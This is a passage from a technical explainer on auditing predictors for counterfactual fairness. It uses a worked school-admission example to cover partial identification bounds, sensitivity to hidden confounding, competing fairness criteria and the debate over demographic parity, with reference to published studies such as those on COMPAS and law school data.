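2. Suppose also that A is unrelated to the pair, as if a lottery had assigned it. The scores of people with A = 0 then reveal the mean and variance of X₀, and the scores of people with A = 1 reveal those of X₁. Nobody's record contains any information about s.
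3. Take a predictor that measures how many standard deviations a person is from their own group's average. It has the same distribution in both groups, so it satisfies demographic parity. For the applicant it gives 6/7.07 = 0.85.
4. Now set A to 0. Given that X₁ = 72, the other score X₀ is normal with mean 70 + 6s and variance 50(1 − s²). The prediction therefore has mean 0.85s and variance 1 − s², and it is certain to stay at 0.85 only if s = 1.

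The same predictor is counterfactually fair if s = 1 and unfair for any other value, and the data are identical in every case. (The formulas in the last step already appeared with s as the share of the variation that carries over to the counterfactual. For these scores, the share and the correlation are the same number.)

An analyst can easily fix s by accident, as Silva's comparison of X = A + e with X = A + e_A shows. In the first equation, a person's noise value is the same whatever A is, so their outcome under a′ is always their outcome under a plus a′ − a. This makes s equal to 1, even though the analyst never specified a correlation. The second equation, like Dawid's version with e₀ and e₁, does not specify the correlation. Subtracting A from X to remove A's influence gives a fair predictor under the first equation but generally an unfair one under the second.

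Silva adds that the 2017 paper used single noise terms as an illustration and did not claim they were the right model everywhere, but they have become standard practice. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) lists additive noise as a common assumption in causal fairness research and adopts it to make the model invertible. An auditor who uses such a model thereby sets s = 1.

De Lara, in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, gives a medical example of how far apart the answers can be. In an invented trial, a dose t leads to a health outcome that is normal with mean 10 sin(πt/14) and standard deviation 1. Raising the dose from 4 to 6 improves health by about 1.9 on average. Alice received a dose of 4 and had an outcome of 5, which is low for that dose. Three models that fit the trial equally well give different answers about what a dose of 6 would have done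 for her:

- If patients keep their rank, her outcome would have been 6.9.
- If the ranks reverse, it would have been 12.6.
- If the two outcomes have a correlation of 0.61, it would have been about 8.0, with a standard deviation of 0.8.

De Lara concludes that an analyst can only choose among such models, since nothing at this level can be estimated. De Lara proposes writing the model in two parts, one for the distributions that experiments can test and one for how a person's potential outcomes are related. An auditor can then change the second part without changing the first.

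### How the applicant's chance of admission depends on luck

If the auditor holds knowledge fixed in both worlds, the only unknown is the correlation r between e₀ and e₁, the applicant's luck with A = 0 and with A = 1. Knowledge accounts for half of the variance of the scores and luck for the other half, so the two scores have correlation s = (1 + r)/2. Substituting s into Silva's formulas gives a counterfactual score with mean 73 + 3r and variance 50(1 − ((1 + r)/2)²).

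| r | Applicant's luck with A = 0 | Mean score | Variance | Chance of admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | The exact opposite | 70 | 50 | 29% |
| 0 | Unrelated | 73 | 37.5 | 44% |
| 0.5 | Half carries over | 74.5 | 21.9 | 54% |
| 1 | The same | 76 | 0 | 100% |

The range from 29 to 100 percent is too wide to answer the applicant's complaint, but some parts of it are more believable than others. A negative r means that people who guess well with A = 1 tend to guess badly with A = 0, and it is hard to think of a reason for that. Ruling out negative values of r raises the lower end to 44 percent.

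An expert can also interpret r. Suppose some sources of luck, such as nerves, would have been the same in both worlds and the rest would have been drawn afresh. Then r is the share of luck's variance that comes from the shared sources. Admission becomes more likely than not when r is above one third, so the expert only has to judge whether the shared sources account for more than a third of the variance.

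Admission is certain at r = 1, but the chance falls to 88 percent at r = 0.95 and 78 percent at r = 0.9. An auditor who reports a counterfactual score of exactly 76 is assuming that luck carries over completely.

Even if we knew the applicant's K exactly, we would still have a range. At K = 0.6, it would run from 42 percent at r = 0, as calculated earlier, to 100 percent at r = 1.

The table also relies on the two kinds of luck being jointly normal. Without that assumption, a model could assign any luck with A = 0 to people who scored exactly 72, and neither group's distribution would change. The applicant's chance could then be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Such a model is contrived, but because it is possible, a sweep over r covers only one reasonable family of models and does not give a worst-case bound.

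### Bounds for a yes/no feature

Silva would like more work on partial identification, which means calculating the full range of answers that fit the data and the stated assumptions. This is easiest for a feature with two values. In the earlier advanced course example, 70 percent of people take the course if A = 0 and 50 percent if A = 1. An auditor wants to know whether someone with A = 1 who did not take the course would have taken it if A had been 0.

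Let q be the share of people who would take the course whatever their A. The two rates then determine the other three types of people:

- 0.7 − q would take it only with A = 0.
- 0.5 − q would take it only with A = 1.
- The remaining q − 0.2 would never take it.

No share can be negative, so q must be between 0.2 and 0.5. With A = 1, half of all people do not take the course, and 0.7 − q of all people are non-takers who would have taken it with A = 0. The probability is therefore (0.7 − q)/0.5, which lies between 0.4 and 1.

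| q | Assumption | Non-taker would have taken it with A = 0 | Taker would also have taken it with A = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Monotone: A = 1 never leads anyone to take it | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.35 | The two choices are independent | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | As many people as possible change | 1 | 0.4 |

The last two columns always average 0.7, because 70% of people with A = 1 would have taken the course with A = 0. An auditor who picks a high figure for the non-takers is therefore picking a low one for the takers. The auditor must use the same q for everyone in the audit.

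*WorldKernel* (2026) uses the same two rates in a medical setting, where 50 percent of people do well untreated and 70 percent do well with treatment. It calculates the probability that a treated person who did well would have done badly without the treatment. The monotone model gives 0.286 and the independent model gives 0.5. The paper also reports putting the question to Claude, a language model, five times and getting 0.40 each time. It describes 0.40 as the answer under independence, but its own calculation for that case gives 0.5. The monotone model gives 0.40 for the reverse question, whether an untreated person who did badly would have done well with treatment.

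The calculation with four types also applies to the school's decisions. The school admits 29 percent of applicants with A = 0 and 13 percent of those with A = 1. Of the rejected applicants with A = 1, between 18 and 33 percent would have been admitted with A = 0, whatever one assumes about luck or knowledge. This range is much narrower than the one for the single applicant.

### Bounds for a whole causal graph

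Most predictors use several features that affect one another. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, derive bounds for this case. They think Kusner and colleagues' Level 1 discards too many features and the other two levels oversimplify how hidden causes work. They assume that the analyst knows the causal graph, each feature has a limited number of values, and the hidden causes of different features are independent, but they assume nothing about the equations.

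Their first result shows when bounds are necessary. The auditor describes a person by a profile, a list of some of the person's features. The data determine the counterfactual probability unless the profile includes a feature that the protected attribute affects and the predictor uses. The applicant's score is such a feature. The auditor would need to know how often an applicant who scores 72 with A = 1 would get each possible score with A = 0, and nobody observes both scores for the same applicant.

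To get the bounds, Wu and colleagues replace the unknown counterfactual value of each such feature with the value that gives the highest prediction, and then with the value that gives the lowest. They subtract the person's actual chance of a good decision from both predictions and compare the results with a tolerance they set at 0.05. The predictor is fair for people with that profile if the whole range lies within 0.05 of zero, and unfair if every value in the range is further from zero than that. Otherwise, the data are not enough to determine whether it is fair.

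They tested this on 100,000 artificial records from a model they had built, so they knew the true answers:

| Profile | Lower bound | True effect | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.328 | 0.399 | Unfair |
| 2 | 0.177 | 0.467 | 0.471 | Unfair |
| 3 | −0.082 | −0.038 | 0.147 | Undetermined |
| 4 | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.374 | Unfair |

All four ranges contain the true effect, and three of them are narrow enough for a verdict. On real census data about income, the paper reports four profiles for a logistic regression that ignored fairness. The effect of sex was at least 0.30 for two of them, but could be anywhere from 0 to 0.32 for the third and from 0 to 0.52 for the fourth.

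These bounds can be wider than necessary because they ignore how common each counterfactual value is. Suppose a school admitted exactly those who took the advanced course. The method would bound a non-taker's chance of admission with A = 0 between 0 and 1, since the best value of the feature guarantees admission and the worst rules it out. But the rates of 0.7 and 0.5 show that this chance is at least 0.4. For the applicant with a score of 72, the method also gives 0 to 1.

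*PC-Fairness* (2019) uses this extra information. It sorts people into types by how they would respond to every combination of causes, like the four types in the course example. A computer then searches for the shares of the types that make the counterfactual effect as large or as small as possible while still reproducing the data. The method covers every unidentified case, including effects along particular paths, and returns a single number when the data determine the answer. In the course example, this means varying q, which gives a range of 0.4 to 1. The method's drawback is the number of types, which is already 100² = 10,000 for a score with 100 possible values and two values of A.

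### Sampling the models that fit

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, by Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, avoids listing every type by drawing models at random. It also drops the assumption that the analyst knows the graph. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run a search algorithm that finds the causal graphs compatible with the data, allowing for hidden common causes.
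2. Remove graphs that contradict what experts know, such as one in which a person's criminal record affects their age.
3. For each remaining graph, draw thousands of models that fit the data, and calculate the fairness measure in each.
4. Pool and sort the results, and report the range that contains the middle 95 percent.

The third step is possible because a hidden cause needs only a limited number of states. Rho and colleagues prove that, if a hidden cause is linked to four yes/no variables, 17 states (2⁴ + 1) are enough to reproduce both the data and the fairness measure, however complicated the real cause is. The sampler gives each record a hidden state, adjusts the equations to match the records, updates how common each state is, and repeats. In a test on 50,000 artificial records, the ranges contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects. (A spurious effect is a difference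 between groups that comes from common causes of the protected attribute and the outcome.)

They then studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica published the data in 2016. The researchers counted a score above 5 out of 10 as high, and estimated how changing a defendant's age or sex would change the chance of a high score:

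| Change | Charge | Prior offences | Change in the chance of a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 to over 30 | Misdemeanour | More than 2 | 0.03 to 0.37 |
| Under 30 to over 30 | Felony | More than 2 | 0.01 to 0.25 |
| Female to male | Misdemeanour | 2 or fewer | 0.08 to 0.47 |
| Female to male | Felony | 2 or fewer | −0.06 to 0.31 |
| Female to male | Misdemeanour | More than 2 | −0.36 to 0.07 |
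| Female to male | Felony | More than 2 | −0.41 to −0.02 |

Four of the six ranges exclude zero, so they indicate the direction of the effect but leave its size very uncertain. For young defendants with few prior offences, the sampler did not converge and the paper gives no figure. Rho and colleagues call their range for the spurious effect of age "too wide to draw any causal conclusion".

The result for race looks much more precise because the graph they settled on has no causal path from race to the score, so the counterfactual effect is zero before any sampling begins. By the definition of Kusner and colleagues, COMPAS would be fair with respect to race. Yet African-American defendants were 23 to 28 percentage points more likely to get a high score, and the graph attributes all of that difference to hidden common causes. Rho and colleagues argue that this should still count as unfair,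 because an algorithm could infer something like a defendant's postcode and use it against them. An analyst who believed that policing gives Black defendants longer records would draw an arrow from race to prior offences, and the effect would no longer be guaranteed to be zero. A range calculated from a single graph does not include this uncertainty about which arrows to draw.

The ranges also leave out the most extreme 5 percent of the sampled models, so they are not worst-case bounds. Which models fall in that 5 percent depends on how the sampler draws them. Unlike with most statistical estimates, a large sample does not make the starting assumptions irrelevant, because the data give no evidence for one value of q over another. A sampler that rarely drew values near 0.2 or 0.5 would produce a range narrower than the full 0.4 to 1 for the course, even with unlimited data. Rho and colleagues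 suggest approximating the worst case with the smallest and largest sampled values, and an auditor should report those as well.

### Requiring fairness under several models

An auditor who cannot choose between models could check whether a predictor is fair under all of them. *When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea for cases where experts disagree about which arrows the graph contains, which paths are unfair, or how much of a feature is signal and how much is noise.

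Exact fairness under every model is usually too strict a requirement. Suppose one expert thinks the applicant's luck would have stayed the same. A fair predictor must then treat a score of 72 with A = 1 like a score of 76 with A = 0. Another expert thinks the luck would have been redrawn, so the applicant could have had any score with A = 0. To satisfy this expert, a predictor must treat 72 with A = 1 like every possible score with A = 0, which is only possible if it gives everyone the same output.

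Russell and colleagues therefore allow some leeway. A predictor is (ε, δ)-approximately fair if changing A changes a person's prediction by no more than ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. In a deterministic model, the change must always stay within ε. To train a predictor f, they minimise

average prediction error + λ × (sum over models of the average of max(0, |f(x, a) − f(x′, a′)| − ε))

where x′ stands for the person's features under a′ in the model concerned. The second part adds a penalty whenever a prediction changes by more than ε. The analyst fits each causal model, generates counterfactual records from it, trains with various values of λ, and keeps the smallest λ that makes the predictor fair enough.

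They tried this on the law school data with the Level 2 and Level 3 models, comparing only Black and white students. For each setting, the condition had to hold for 95 percent of the students under both models. As ε shrank, the predictor's error rose from that of an unconstrained predictor toward that of a constant one, which predicts the same grade for everyone. On the COMPAS data, with two models that differed in some of their arrows, the predictors clearly outperformed a constant one even when δ was small.

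When one of the models redraws luck, a predictor can need a lot of leeway even if it removes the whole four-point penalty. One such predictor is the applicant's score minus the group average, which is 6 for this applicant. If r = 0, its counterfactual value with A = 0 has mean 3 and variance 37.5, so it is within five points of 6 only 53 percent of the time. With ε = 5, δ would have to be at least 0.47. All of this apparent unfairness comes from luck, and it would be just as large if A had no effect on scores.

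Russell and colleagues also considered giving each model a probability and averaging over them. They decided against it because a predictor can be fair on average and still very unfair under one model, and a regulator may ask about the worst case. The same argument applies to reporting, since averaging the applicant's 44 percent and 100 percent would give 72 percent, a figure neither expert believes. However, checking every listed model does not protect against models missing from the list.

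### Hidden confounding

All the calculations for the applicant have assumed that A is unrelated to the other causes of the score. Hidden confounding means that this assumption is false, or that unobserved causes link other variables that the model treats as separate. Suppose people in one region more often have A = 1 and also have worse schools. The region then accounts for some of the four-point gap between the groups. If it accounts for c points, A itself lowers the score by only 4 − c points, and the applicant would have scored 76 − c with replayed luck. The school would still have rejected the applicant if c were above 2.

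In such cases, analysts can use sensitivity analysis. They assume some confounding, recalculate the effect, and increase the confounding until the conclusion changes. An expert then judges whether that much confounding is plausible. Statisticians have used this reasoning since the early debates about smoking and lung cancer. It also applies to the applicant's luck, where the conclusion changed at r = 1/3.

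Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues adapted the method to counterfactual fairness in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019). They start with a working model in which the noise terms of different features are independent, and train a predictor on the model's residuals. Then they fit a second model in which the noise terms have correlation p, use it to generate each person's counterfactual features, and pass these through the predictor. If the working model were right, the predictions would not change. The average squared change measures the unfairness, and plotting it against p shows how quickly the predictor becomes unfair. With more than two features, they use a computer to search for the combination of correlations, up to a chosen limit, that produces the most unfairness.

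In the law school data, p was the correlation between the noise in college grades and the noise in test scores. Unfairness jumped at small values of p, changed little between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slight error in the model caused the first jump and numerical problems caused the last rise. They found a similar curve when they used survey data from staff in Britain's National Health Service to predict health from three measures of satisfaction at work.

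These curves are hard to interpret. In a purely linear model with plenty of data, p would make no difference, because the gap between the groups' averages already determines how much each mark changes with A. The unfairness must therefore come from something else, such as nonlinear terms or how they fitted the models. They also report that two ordinary predictors were more unfair at every value of p, but they measured that unfairness as distance from the fair predictor, which is a different quantity. Finally, their models use additive noise, so every person keeps their luck, and varying p in this way does not vary r.

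*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) allows hidden causes to affect the protected attribute, as the region does, and does not assume additive noise. A number Γ limits how strong the confounding can be. If Γ = 1, the hidden causes have the same distribution among people with a given A as they would if A had been assigned at random. Larger values allow the two distributions to differ more. For any Γ, the paper gives the smallest and largest possible direct, indirect and spurious effects, and these bounds are as narrow as the assumptions permit.

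On artificial data, the bounds of Schröder and colleagues contained the true effects once Γ was large enough. A predictor trained to be fair on the assumption of no confounding still had a direct effect of about 0.05 to 0.06. However, these effects are averages over groups, so they have the weakness that the coin example showed. Schröder and colleagues also distinguish their criterion from counterfactual fairness.

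### When the range is too wide

A range is too wide if its two ends would lead to different decisions. The auditor can narrow it by adding assumptions, and should show how much each one contributes. For the applicant:

| Assumptions | Chance of admission with A = 0 |
|---|---|
| Only the distribution of scores in each group | 0 to 100% |
| Knowledge stays the same, and luck is jointly normal | 29 to 100% |
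| Also, good luck in one world does not mean bad luck in the other | 44 to 100% |
| Also, no more than half of the luck carries over | 44 to 54% |

For the advanced course, assuming that the two choices are not negatively correlated narrows the range from 0.4–1 to 0.4–0.7. Assuming monotonicity narrows it to exactly 0.4. Both assumptions may be reasonable, but a larger dataset would not make either one more reasonable.

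Better measurement can sometimes replace an assumption. If A stands for the name a marker sees, the school can have copies of the same answers marked under different names. The applicant's guesses and lack of sleep are the same in every copy, so only the marker's inconsistency still varies by chance. The school cannot do this if A stands for a characteristic the applicant has had since birth.

The auditor can also ask a less specific question. Wu and colleagues' first result shows that the difficulty comes from including the score in the person's profile. Leaving the score out gives a precise answer, a rise in the group's admission rate from 13 to 29 percent. Asking only about rejected applicants gives a range of 18 to 33 percent. The auditor can use these figures to show that the school's rule harms the group, but not to determine whether it harmed the applicant.

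If the applicant still wants an individual answer, it is most useful to report the point at which the answer changes. With A = 0, the applicant would probably have been admitted if more than a third of their luck had carried over. The auditor should name the expert who judged whether that much would have carried over, and give the expert's reasons.

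## Testing a predictor and reading the result

Once an auditor has decided what to hold fixed, testing a predictor mostly means running it on changed records and comparing the predictions. But a careless comparison can make a fair rule look worse than an unfair one.

### From inputs to verdict

The auditor needs the ability to run the predictor, the records of the people it scored, a causal model, and a decision about the noise. The audit then has six steps:

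1. Choose a criterion and a tolerance before looking at any results.
2. For each person, infer the latent variables and the noise from their features and A.
3. Generate the person's features under every other value of A. To redraw noise in both worlds, also generate new features under their actual A.
4. Run the predictor on each set of features. If it takes A as an input, change that input too.
5. Compare the predictions for each person, then summarise the results by group and by the direction of the change.
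6. Repeat the calculation under any other assumptions that the evidence leaves open.

The predictor is fair if it stays within the tolerance under all of these assumptions, and unfair if it exceeds the tolerance under all of them. Otherwise the verdict is undetermined.

*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* describes two summary rates. The positive switch rate is the share of rejected people whom the predictor would accept if A were changed, and the negative switch rate is the share of accepted people whom it would reject. With replayed noise, the school's rule has a positive switch rate of 18 percent and a negative rate of zero for applicants with A = 1. For applicants with A = 0, the positive rate is zero and the negative rate is 55 percent. An auditor who pooled the groups would see decisions switch in both directions and could miss that every switch favours A = 0.

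### Three criteria

The auditor can choose between three criteria from the 2017 paper and its supplement:

| Criterion | Requirement, given X = x and A = a |
|---|---|
| Equal distributions | Ŷ(a, U) and Ŷ(a′, U) have the same distribution |
| Equality for every individual | Ŷ(a, U) = Ŷ(a′, U) with probability 1 |
| Small probability of change | If the actual prediction is y, the probability that Ŷ(a′, U) ≠ y is below a chosen bound |

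The official definition requires equal distributions. Kusner and colleagues mention equality for every individual as a stricter alternative. They call the probability of change the probability of sufficiency. They consider it useful for assessing an existing decision process but unnatural for designing a new one, because it uses the decision as evidence about the person's background variables and a designer has no decision yet. This objection doesn't apply to an audit, where the decision has already been made.

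With replayed noise and a predictor that is a fixed function of X and A, requiring equal distributions is the same as requiring equal predictions for every individual. The actual prediction is certain, as with the school's rule, so the counterfactual prediction must match it with certainty, which makes the probability of change zero.

Some papers build this individual comparison into the definition. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* requires the predictions to match for each value u of the background variables. *FairPFN* (2025) calls a criterion of this kind "unit-level" and distinguishes it from a population-level version.

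If the auditor redraws noise only where A changes, the actual prediction is still a single value, so the two criteria coincide. However, a predictor that responds to a noisy feature will rarely satisfy either.

The criteria give different results when the auditor redraws the noise e in both worlds. Suppose the applicant's many other tests show that K = 0.6. The score of 72 then implies that e = 0.6. The school could remove the four-point penalty by using the corrected score X + 4A, which equals 70 + 5K + 5e. When e is redrawn, this applicant's corrected score has a mean of 73 and a standard deviation of five points, whether A is 1 or 0. The distributions are equal, but two independent draws will almost never give the same score.

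With a threshold of 74, the applicant has a 42 percent chance of admission in each world. If the auditor draws the luck separately in each world, the two decisions will differ 49 percent of the time (2 × 0.42 × 0.58), although A has no effect on either.

Kusner and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a predictor adds its own random noise separately in each world. The predictions in the two worlds would then almost never be equal, even if they had the same distribution, and Kusner and colleagues think it is unclear whether such noise would be unfair. Redrawing the luck in a test score has the same effect, even when the predictor itself isn't random. An auditor who redraws noise in both worlds should therefore compare the distributions of the predictions.

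### When counterfactual fairness becomes conditional parity

In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince and colleagues prove that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to conditional parity when the noise is redrawn in both worlds. Under conditional parity, predictions for people with the same value of the latent variable V have the same distribution in every group. The result assumes that V is independent of A and recoverable, and that the noise is independent of A once V is known.

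The proof has three main steps:

1. A person's record reveals their value of V, say v. The auditor keeps v and redraws everything else, so no other information in the record matters.
2. The auditor sets A to a′ and redraws the noise. The new features have the same distribution as the features of real people with V = v and A = a′, because A is unrelated to both V and the noise.
3. The counterfactual prediction therefore has the same distribution as the predictions for those real people. This is true for the actual value a as well as for a′. Counterfactual fairness for this record thus means that the two groups have the same distribution of predictions at v.

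Every value of V belongs to some record, apart from values with probability zero, so the argument works in both directions.

The auditor can use this result to test a predictor without generating counterfactual records, by sorting people by V and comparing the groups at each level. If V is continuous, the auditor has to divide it into intervals. Wide intervals mix people with different values of V, while narrow ones may contain too few people from one group.

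To measure unfairness at one level, Generali Lince and colleagues find the distribution closest to all the groups' distributions and average the groups' squared distances from it. At any K, the school's two groups have score distributions of the same shape, four points apart. If the groups are the same size, the closest common distribution lies two points from each, so the unfairness is 2² = 4. The corrected score has an unfairness of zero.

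One test score does not reveal K exactly, but the equivalence still holds if everyone's record in both groups passes. Let d(K) be the difference between the two groups' chances of admission at knowledge level K. A record passes if d averages zero over the values of K consistent with it. Averaging over the admitted applicants with A = 0 shows that d times that group's chance of admission averages zero across all levels of K. The same is true for A = 1. Subtracting one result from the other shows that d² averages zero, so d is zero at practically every level. Recoverability matters because it lets the auditor sort people by V and check.

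The assumption that knowledge, K, is independent of A is harder to drop. If A affects knowledge through schooling, comparing people with the same K treats that effect as acceptable. An auditor who considers the effect unfair would have to compare people with the same h, the part of knowledge that A does not affect.

### Equality for individuals is stronger

If a predictor gives each person the same output under both values of A when their noise stays the same, it also satisfies conditional parity. Among people with a particular K, each person's predictions with A = 0 and A = 1 match, so the two sets of predictions have the same distribution. Because A is unrelated to knowledge and luck, those are also the distributions in the two real groups at that K.

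The reverse is false. If the school knows K, it can work out e from the score and use the predictor K + (1 − 2A)e, which gives K + e for applicants with A = 0 and K − e for applicants with A = 1. Good and bad luck of the same size are equally likely, so both groups have the same distribution of predictions at each K. But good luck raises the prediction for applicants with A = 0 and lowers it for those with A = 1. An applicant with A = 1, K = 0.6 and e = 0.6 gets a prediction of 0, but would have got 1.2 with A = 0.

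### Four predictors and three ways to treat noise

The table applies the equal-distributions criterion to this applicant, assuming that the auditor knows K. It lists the prediction with A = 1 first, then the prediction with A = 0.

| Predictor | Noise replayed | Noise resampled in the counterfactual only | Noise resampled in both worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, X | Fails: 72 and 76 | Fails: 72 and a distribution with mean 73 | Fails: means of 69 and 73 |
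| Corrected score, X + 4A | Passes: 76 and 76 | Fails: 76 and a distribution with mean 73 | Passes: mean 73 in both |
| Knowledge, K | Passes: 0.6 and 0.6 | Passes: 0.6 and 0.6 | Passes: 0.6 and 0.6 |
| K + (1 − 2A)e | Fails: 0 and 1.2 | Fails: 0 and a distribution with mean 0.6 | Passes: mean 0.6 in both |

The raw score fails everywhere because it still includes the penalty.

The corrected score contains only K and e. It passes when both stay the same or when e has the same distribution in both worlds. It fails when the auditor compares the applicant's actual good luck with average luck.

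K always passes because neither A nor the noise affects it. An estimate of K from the score does not always pass. In the original model, the best estimate is (X + 4A − 70)/10, which is the corrected score on a different scale. For this applicant the estimate is 0.6, but it averages 0.3 if the auditor redraws luck only where A changes and then recalculates it. A school that bases admissions on estimated knowledge would therefore get the same verdicts as one that uses the corrected score.

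The last predictor passes only when the auditor redraws noise in both worlds. It penalises one group for good luck, but if an applicant has no claim to the benefit of a good day, swapping good luck for bad treats nobody worse on average at any level of knowledge. People who find it strange to call this predictor fair probably think luck should count for something.

### The false alarm

The corrected score fails in the middle column only because the auditor redraws the applicant's luck. The score would also fall from 76 to an average of 73 if the auditor redrew the luck but left A at 1.

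The error can be large enough to reverse the ranking of two rules. The next table gives the percentage of applicants with A = 1 whose decision would change. The auditor compares each person's actual decision with a new one:

| How the auditor obtains the new decision | Admit if X ≥ 74 | Admit if X + 4A ≥ 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Set A to 0 and replay luck | 16% | 0% |
| Set A to 0 and redraw luck | 26% | 28% |
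| Leave A at 1 and redraw luck | 16% | 28% |

When the auditor redraws luck only in the counterfactual, the corrected rule appears slightly worse than the rule with the penalty. The last row is a control that shows how many decisions would change if the auditor redrew luck and did nothing else. For the corrected rule, also changing A does not increase that number.

The direction of the changes also helps in judging fairness. Under the uncorrected rule, setting A to 0 and redrawing luck moves 21 percent of the group from rejection to admission and 5 percent from admission to rejection. Under the corrected rule, 14 percent move in each direction. Equal numbers do not prove fairness, because real effects of A on different people can cancel out. The auditor should redraw luck in both worlds and compare the results separately for each level of knowledge.

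The law school plots in the 2017 paper avoided this false alarm, since the researchers drew new noise for both sets of records.

### The dispute over demographic parity

Conditional parity implies demographic parity if the latent variable K has the same distribution in every group, because averaging equal conditional distributions over the same distribution of K gives equal overall distributions. The reverse is false here too, as the predictor (1 − 2A)K shows. It equals K for one group and −K for the other. Its overall distribution is the same in both groups, but its predictions rise with knowledge in one and fall with knowledge in the other.

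Kusner and colleagues had already discussed demographic parity in their supplement, where Lemma 2 gives two conditions under which a predictor satisfies it. A and X must determine all the background variables the predictor uses, and any observed variables it uses must be independent of A given those background variables. For example, if X = αA + e and the predictor uses only e, then A and X determine e. Since e is independent of A, so is the prediction.

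In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity, and that any predictor that satisfies demographic parity can be trivially modified to be counterfactually fair. If they were right, auditors could replace most of the causal analysis with a comparison of predictions between two groups.

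Rosenblatt and Witter argue from counterfactual fairness to demographic parity by averaging over everyone in a group. For each person, the predictor's latent input has a probability distribution given their record. The average of these distributions over the group is the latent variable's original distribution, which is independent of A. Changing A does not affect a fair predictor's output, so the predictions have the same distribution in each group. Rosenblatt and Witter point out that this gives a simple test: if the distribution of predictions differs between groups, the predictor is not counterfactually fair.

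For the other direction, they take the output of a predictor that satisfies demographic parity and call it the latent variable. A new predictor returns this variable unchanged. Changing A while holding the latent variable fixed does not change the output, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

Silva replied that this confuses a mathematical construction with a cause. Calling a number a latent variable does not show that it would have stayed the same if the person's A had been different. One could use the same argument to call (1 − 2A)K fair. Its output has the same distribution in both groups, but changing a person's A would reverse its sign. Silva's example with two potential scores, whose correlation we cannot learn from any data, shows that the problem remains even if A is effectively random.

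Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that demographic parity need not imply counterfactual fairness once someone has specified a causal model. Their theorem applies to someone who has only a predictor and can choose any causal model. It is little help in an audit, because an auditor's model has to describe how the scores came about.

Silva accepts the argument from counterfactual fairness to demographic parity only when A is unconfounded and the predictor uses nothing but A and features that A affects. The argument fails if the predictor uses a characteristic that differs between the groups but is not caused by A. Suppose people in one region more often have A = 1, and the school gives extra points to applicants from that region. Using the region is counterfactually fair by Lemma 1, but the two groups would have different admission rates. Path-specific fairness also allows some group differences.

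Estimating the latent variable can cause another failure. Recall the model in which the test measures knowledge better in one group:

- X = 70 + 7K + e if A = 0
- X = 66 + 5K + 5e if A = 1

The best estimate of K is 0.14(X − 70) for the first group and 0.1(X − 66) for the second. K has the same distribution in both groups, but its estimates have a standard deviation of 0.99 in the first and 0.71 in the second. A school that admits applicants with an estimate of at least 1 would admit 16 percent of the first group and 8 percent of the second. Rosenblatt and Witter's averaging argument would apply to random draws from each person's distribution of K, but it does not cover best estimates, which leave out the remaining uncertainty about K.

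They also compared six algorithms on law school data and reported that two simple ones outperformed the three from the 2017 paper. Silva objects that their version of Level 1 used every feature except the protected attributes, whereas Level 1 allows only features that the protected attributes do not affect. Poor results for that version are therefore weak evidence about counterfactual fairness.

Generali Lince and colleagues regard their result as compatible with Silva's because theirs concerns parity within each level of the latent variable. They simulated data in which ability raises a feature in one group and lowers it in the other. A method that equalised only the groups' overall distributions achieved demographic parity but left a quarter of the original counterfactual unfairness. On the law school data, with a latent variable from the Level 2 model, the same method removed more than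 99 percent of the departure from demographic parity and about 91 percent of the counterfactual unfairness. The two criteria can therefore be close in practice, but an auditor cannot tell whether they are without estimating the latent variable.

Comparing groups is still an easy first check. If A is unconfounded, the predictor uses no other characteristics related to A, and its latent inputs are recoverable, a difference between groups shows that the predictor is not counterfactually fair. The school's admission rates of 29 and 13 percent are enough to show this, though equal rates would not have established counterfactual fairness.

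### Noise in the recovered variables

In most audits, the recovered latent variables contain error. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* tests what happens when this error is random. In its simulated data, it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 to latent variables with a standard deviation of 1, then measures the total effect, which is the average change in a predictor's output when A changes.

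| Predictor | Numerical outcome: exact latent variables | Numerical outcome: noisy latent variables | Ten categories: exact latent variables | Ten categories: noisy latent variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the latent variables | 0.000 | 0.267 | 0.000 | 0.235 |
| Ordinary predictor | 1.219 | 1.219 | 0.543 | 0.543 |

Neither the latent variables nor the added noise depends on A, so the whole effect in the first row is spurious. It is 22 percent as large as the ordinary predictor's effect in the numerical task and 43 percent in the task with ten categories. An auditor with a strict tolerance would reject this predictor even though it cannot respond to A.

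The paper also studies prediction sets, which are meant to contain the true outcome with a chosen probability. It compares each person's sets under the two values of A and scores their disparity from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). On the law school data, noise raised this disparity from 0 to 0.055 for the predictor that used only latent variables, compared with 0.405 for the standard method. The false alarm was small here, but it grew with the noise on all the datasets.

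By contrast, Generali Lince and colleagues found that independent noise in the latent variable did little harm, probably because they compared whole distributions, where random errors in individual predictions largely cancel out. The total effect counts every individual change, whatever its direction.

The auditor can estimate the size of the false alarm by testing a predictor that is fair by construction, such as one that uses only simulated latent variables. Any unfairness it appears to have comes from the procedure, so the auditor should not treat a difference of that size in the real predictor as evidence of unfairness. This check works for random errors, but it won't reveal an estimate that has absorbed the effect of A.

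### Audits that change only the inputs

Some audits use no latent variables. The auditor changes the protected attribute in a person's record, leaves the other inputs unchanged, and runs the predictor again.

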